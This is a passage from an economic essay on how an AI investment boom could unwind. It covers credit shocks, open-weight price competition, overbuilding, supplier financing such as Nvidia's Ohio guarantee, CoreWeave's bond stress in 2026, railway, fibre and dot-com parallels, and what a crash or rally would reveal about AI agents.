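If agents disappoint, customers stop giving them more work, and some cancel. The laboratories' revenue flattens. A laboratory that depends partly on investors' money, as OpenAI does, then finds it harder to raise more and asks its cloud suppliers to delay or shrink its contracts, so the suppliers order fewer chips. Investors can anticipate this and may sell within hours of the first bad report. Data center construction would probably take a year or more to slow down, because companies have already signed contracts, ordered chips and poured concrete.

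A credit shock starts with lenders, and it can cut investment even if no customers leave and AI agents get no worse. Suppose a neocloud has $2 billion of its own money and lenders will finance 80% of the equipment it buys, so it can buy $10 billion of chips. If lenders get nervous and will finance only 60%, it can buy $5 billion, half as much.

Losses make lenders nervous. If those $10 billion of chips fall in value to $7 billion, the neocloud still owes $8 billion on them. It has lost the money it put into the chips, and its lenders would lose $1 billion if they seized and sold them. The lenders would then probably lend less to its competitors too, including the well-run ones.

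Cheap rival models hurt the laboratories first. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so cloud companies compete to offer it for little more than the cost of the computing. Suppose a laboratory charges $10 for work that costs it $4 in computing, and a good enough open model becomes available for $5. If the laboratory matches that price, its margin drops from $6 to $1, and it has to sell six times as much work to make the same gross profit. It may soon be unable to pay for research.

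Chip makers could gain from the same price cut. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, they spend 50% more in total and use three times the computing. But if the new model is cheap because it needs only a tenth of the computing, customers have to buy ten times as much work to keep the existing chips busy.

This is why companies that sell computing like to give models away. On 1 December 2026, Amazon unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo and its shares rose 1.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Nvidia announced new models the same day. A cheap model brings both companies customers even if it takes sales from an AI laboratory, but Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it could lose money if Anthropic loses sales.

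Companies can also build too much while demand is growing quickly. Suppose demand for computing will double in two years, from 100 units to 200, and four companies each build enough to serve the 40% of the market they expect to win. They end up with 320 units, more than a third of which stand idle. Rents can then fall sharply. If an hour on a chip costs its owner $3 including the purchase price, but only $0.60 in electricity and staff, renting out an idle chip for anything above $0.60 is better than leaving it idle. Every owner has the same reason to cut prices, and nobody earns back what the chips cost.

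At the same rate of growth, customers would fill the idle units in about 16 months. Alphabet or a company like it could wait that long, but a company with loan payments due every quarter might not.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer or helps it borrow, and the customer spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports a $7 billion profit on the sale. If the laboratory then fails, the chip maker has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips. But if investors had expected a sale like that every year and valued the company at 20 times its yearly profit, shareholders would lose $140 billion, almost 50 times as much.

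Supplier finance, in which chip suppliers fund their own customers, is not fraudulent in itself. The chips exist and people use them, and carmakers have lent money to car buyers for a century. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, writes that calling the whole system a Ponzi scheme would be irresponsible. He worries that supplier finance makes independent demand look stronger than it is, and that one default would spread quickly when the valuations of supplier and customer depend on the same revenue.

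Nvidia's largest arrangement is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy will build and own and OpenAI has leased for 20 years. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion to finance chips, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The deal it signed in August caps its guarantee at $105 billion. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site and gets a stake in SB Energy.

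Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia has guaranteed the data centres' future value, though some accounts, including Minevich's, describe this as a guarantee of OpenAI's lease. Nvidia doesn't have to pay unless OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same rent and, if it can't find one, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has promised to repay.

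The protection would work well if OpenAI failed while computing was still scarce, because another laboratory would take over the lease and Nvidia might owe nothing. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, few companies would want 4.25 gigawatts of data centre. If Nvidia had guaranteed $100 billion and the site sold for $40 billion, Nvidia would owe $60 billion while its chip sales were also falling, and an insolvent OpenAI's promise to repay it would be worth little.

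None of this can happen soon. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the guarantee takes effect in stages as data centres are ready for use, starting in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Kress put Nvidia's guarantees for other cloud companies' leases at no more than $3.5 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research.

Even paying the full $105 billion guarantee would probably not ruin Nvidia, which sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. A fall in orders is a much bigger danger. If customers halved their orders, Nvidia would lose about $178 billion of sales a year. It has also committed $279 billion to secure supplies and manufacturing capacity, so in a slump it could have to pay for chips it couldn't sell.

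### CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026

In April 2026 CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI and Meta, sold $2.75 billion of bonds that pay 9.75% a year. By 14 October the bonds had fallen to 81 cents on the dollar, so a buyer who held them to maturity would earn more than 15% a year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day.

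Lenders can insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 5.47% of the insured sum per year at the end of June and 8.81% on 12 October. Later that week the price reached about 12%, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

That price can be turned into a rough probability. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, an insurer who charges 12% a year breaks even when the chance of default is 12/60, or 20% a year. Over five years this comes to

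1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) = 63%

Minevich cites the same figure from Reuters. The figure is surely higher than the real chance, because insurers charge for taking the risk as well as for their expected losses. The June insurance price gives 37% by the same method, so the market's estimate rose sharply in under four months.

Agents had little to do with this. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate in September for the first time since 2023, and on 14 October a bad inflation report helped push the yield on ten-year US government bonds to about 5.19%. The war with Iran had raised oil prices, and bond yields were at their highest in more than 20 years, as Ma (2026) reported in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* When investors can earn 5% from government bonds, they want a much higher return from a company with as much debt as CoreWeave.

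CoreWeave's third-quarter results show why they were worried. It had revenue of $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier, and an operating profit of $207 million. But interest cost it $846 million, four times that profit, so it lost $709 million. It owed $46.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It was paying about 7% a year in interest on that debt, which took up 23% of its revenue. At 15%, interest would take up 48%. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many such companies borrow for short periods, and "you can't refinance it at 15%".

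CoreWeave found other funding instead of building less, which would have been the next step in the chain. It said it would sell no more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027. Instead, it planned to borrow against particular customer contracts at an expected 7% to 7.5%, and it expected about $9 billion in advance payments from customers within three months. It now plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, and Dina notes that its spending is still rising. Its contracted future revenue also grew, from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September.

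A lender with a claim on a contract is paid first from that contract's rent. The owners of the April bonds get what is left, so each new secured loan can leave them worse off even as it keeps the company building. The 15% on those bonds therefore mainly reflects how little investors think bondholders would recover if CoreWeave failed, and is a poor measure of what the company pays to expand. CoreWeave also depends more heavily on its customers than before, and some of them are laboratories that need investors' money themselves.

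Nvidia, which owns part of CoreWeave, has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, through 2032. The agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion, which is small compared with CoreWeave's debts, and it did not stop CoreWeave's bonds from falling.

The trouble didn't spread far in October. The riskiest US corporate bonds, those rated CCC, paid 12.67 percentage points more than government bonds, up from 9.04 in May, but the average for all bonds below investment grade was only 3.16 points. A wider credit shock could come through private credit, lending by investment funds rather than banks. Carlyle, one of the largest such lenders, estimates that private credit could supply about $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, and warns lenders to limit their exposure before construction speeds up further. Pension funds and insurance companies supply much of this money, so losses could reach people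 who have never bought AI shares.

### Railways and fibre

In Britain in the 1840s, investors lost heavily on railways even though the technology worked as promised. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and August 1845, then fell by about two thirds by 1850. Over the same years, companies extended the network from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and the number of passengers more than doubled. New lines often took traffic from old ones, and although total income rose, companies had to spread it over far more track and many more shares, so dividends shrank.

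Investors had usually paid only a deposit for their shares and promised to pay the rest when the company needed it. As construction went on, companies called for that money, and investors who had counted on selling at a profit had to find cash while interest rates were rising. Many sold other shares to get it, which pushed prices down further. The laboratories' promises to buy computing for years ahead work in a similar way, and few people notice them while money is easy to raise.

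Railway construction also kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. In 1847 it took up nearly 7% of Britain's national income, about twice AI's present share of the US economy. A fall in share prices in 2026 could therefore come well before a fall in AI investment, so continued building is weak evidence that share prices haven't peaked.

Telecoms companies made a worse mistake in the 1990s. People in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than a twelvefold increase each year. The mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. A planner who believed the industry claim would have expected traffic to grow nearly 2,000-fold in three years, when it actually grew about eightfold.

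Companies borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars and laid tens of millions of miles of fibre. By common estimates, less than 5% of it was carrying traffic in 2002. The wholesale price of an internet connection fell from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to about $120 in 2003, according to the industry analyst William Norton. Traffic that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, so customers would have spent about three times as much even at a tenth of the price. That was far too little to repay the loans. The network operator Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and a buyer later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company.

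Supplier finance made the losses worse. The equipment maker Lucent had promised to lend its customers about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. When some of those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the orders, and its shares fell from about $84 in late 1999 to less than $1 in October 2002. Nvidia's guarantees also equal a little over a quarter of its annual sales at the current rate. But Nvidia makes much more profit on each sale than Lucent did, and it would have to pay only after a tenant failed and SB Energy tried to find another.

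### What is different about chips

Later internet users benefited from the telecoms companies' losses. Fibre in the ground lasts for decades, and new owners who had bought it cheaply could charge low prices and still make a profit. This helped online video and cloud computing to grow. But AI chips bought in 2026 will be close to worthless by the early 2030s. If customers take that long to find good uses for agents, only the buildings and power connections will still be useful, and someone will have to pay for new chips.

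A chip glut should end sooner than the fibre glut did, however. If chips last five years and nobody replaces them, about a fifth of the supply disappears each year. Unused fibre stays in place, and engineers kept finding ways to send more data through each strand, which made the fibre glut bigger.

Interest rates also matter less for short-lived equipment. To pay off a $100 investment over 40 years, a railway owner needs about $7.50 a year at an interest rate of 7%, and $15 at 15%. The owner of a chip that lasts five years needs about $24 a year at 7%, and $30 at 15%. The higher rate doubles what the railway has to earn but adds only about 22% to what the chip has to earn. Tighter credit is more dangerous to an AI company when its loans come due and it can't get new ones.

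The fibre comparison also fails in a way that favours the optimists, because nearly all of the fibre was idle, whereas computing was scarce in late 2026. However, the laboratories' own research caused much of that scarcity.

### Who survived the dot-com crash

The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon and Pets.com were both selling goods online at a loss. In February 2000, a month before the peak, Amazon raised about $670 million by selling bonds in Europe. Pets.com went public the same month but raised much less, and it closed in November. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company had enough cash to last until it made a profit.

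Amazon survived partly because of timing, but it also had a better business. Still, nobody could have predicted which companies would survive just from knowing whether online shopping worked. Goldfarb and Kirsch, working with David Miller, found that nearly half of the dot-com companies they studied were still operating in 2004, about the normal survival rate for a young industry. For AI companies too, the cash they have when investors stop funding them may matter as much as the quality of their agents. By that measure, Anthropic, with the money from its share sale, is far better placed than OpenAI.

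Shareholders can do badly even if a company survives and grows. Cisco sold much of the equipment that ran the early internet, and its profits eventually rose far above their 2000 level. But its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

### The falls of 2025 and 2026

AI shares have already fallen sharply several times. If premise 5 is right, bad news about what AI can do for customers should have caused the largest falls.

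| Fall | Trigger | Size | Recovery | Bearing on premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap, capable open-weight model | Nvidia down 17%, or about $590 billion, in a day | Nvidia at a new record by June 2025 | Against: investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, not that it would fail |
| August 2025 | The MIT report's 95% figure, and a remark by Altman that investors were overexcited | Nasdaq down about 2% in two days, Palantir down 9% in one | Nasdaq at a new record within three weeks | Right kind of trigger, very small effect |
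| October and November 2026 | Rising bond yields, CoreWeave's debt, Nvidia's change of chief executive | Nvidia down more than 30% in six weeks; chip index 42.5% below its June record | Chip index had regained about a quarter of its loss by 3 December | Weak: credit and one company's troubles explain much of it |
| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's delayed filing | Chip index down 6.4%, Nvidia down 7.8%, S&P 500 down 1.5% | Too early to judge | The best support so far, if weak agents caused the flat revenue |

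In August 2025 investors heard the kind of news that premise 5 is about, and shares fell the least. They may have doubted the report or expected the next models to do better. DeepSeek's release caused a far bigger loss because it suggested that AI was getting cheaper to build.

The autumn of 2026 is harder to interpret because Nvidia had problems of its own. It lost about $1.8 trillion in market value between its record close on 6 October and 13 November, according to Euronews' *Nvidia has lost nearly $2tn in value* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the finance chief took over temporarily. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November (ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026), and he was still chief executive on 4 December. Articles from November therefore disagree about who leads the company.

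That day Nvidia said it would file its quarterly report late because it had found weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. It is also checking whether certain shipments of advanced chips in Taiwan complied with US rules, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). These problems are serious for Nvidia's shareholders, but they have nothing to do with whether AI agents work.

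But they can't explain the whole fall on 4 December. Shortly before the close, Broadcom was down 8.1% and Advanced Micro Devices 7.8%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Both compete with Nvidia and might have gained if investors had been worried only about its management. CoreWeave was down 12%. In Tokyo, the report about OpenAI's revenue helped turn a 15% gain for SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, into a 7% loss by the end of the day. Oracle, which is counting on OpenAI as a customer, fell to its lowest price in more than three years (The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

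Higher borrowing costs can't explain the sell-off either. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that bond yields fell that day and that traders reduced their bets on interest-rate rises in 2027 after a weak jobs report. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Investors were selling AI stocks in particular, and news about OpenAI's sales was a large part of the reason. But if customers were moving to Anthropic, that was bad news about only one seller of agents.

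None of these falls counts as a burst, because AI investment hadn't shrunk. The closest thing to a decline is a drop in worldwide funding of AI companies, which Minevich puts at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $103.3 billion in the third. But a few enormous deals can inflate one quarter's total, and borrowing rose. Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. With more debt, a fall in revenue would do more damage than the same fall would have two years ago.

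### Record highs after every alarm

Optimists have heard these warnings before. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus, asked on 16 October how many canaries "we killed in the coal mine" over the last three years, only for the market to reach new highs. Ma's examples are Nvidia's market value passing each trillion-dollar mark from $2 trillion to $5 trillion, DeepSeek, borrowing by cloud companies, the circular deals, the war with Iran and a collapse in South Korean shares. Profits kept rising throughout, and investors who sold at the first warning missed most of the gains.

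The pessimists answer that in every boom, prices reach a new record after each scare except the last. Ma adds that traders' habit of buying after each scare may itself be a sign of a bubble. Greenwood and colleagues found that the industries that crashed had, on average, kept rising after they first looked overheated.

Six false alarms are only modest evidence that the market is sound. Suppose each alarm has a 5% chance of starting a crash in a sound market and a 15% chance in a fragile one. A sound market would then get through all six 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and a fragile one 38% of the time (0.85⁶). Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think it 66% likely that the market is sound. The alarms weren't really independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

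Greenhaus is less confident about credit. He doesn't expect AI companies to be able to finance themselves indefinitely if interest rates keep rising, and said he didn't know whether another quarter or half a percentage point would be too much. In early December, traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter of a point within days. The optimists' reply also stays true only if shares reach a new record, and chip shares were still far below their previous one in early December.

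### Reading a crash or a rally

A crash would be strong evidence that agents had failed only if it were much more likely when agents fail than when they succeed. Suppose someone thinks agents have an even chance of disappointing over the next two years. She puts the chance of a crash at 65% if they do and 50% if they don't, because credit, competition or overbuilding could cause one anyway. After a crash, she should raise her estimate that agents had disappointed from 50% to about 57%. Without a crash, she should lower it to about 41%. Critics who think a crash would prove that agents had failed must believe that the other triggers are very unlikely, which is hard to defend after the events of October 2026.

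A crash could also hold agents back by leaving the laboratories with less to spend on developing future models. If agents then improved slowly, critics might take it as proof that the technology had reached its limit, when the cause was a shortage of money. Similarly, British railway companies abandoned many planned lines in the late 1840s, including some that would have carried plenty of passengers.

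Rallies deserve the same caution. On 1 December the chip designer Cerebras rose 17% because it announced a partnership with Nvidia, and Advanced Micro Devices rose 8.4% because Waymo chose its processors for robotaxis. Neither announcement included information on whether an agent could do a day's office work without supervision.
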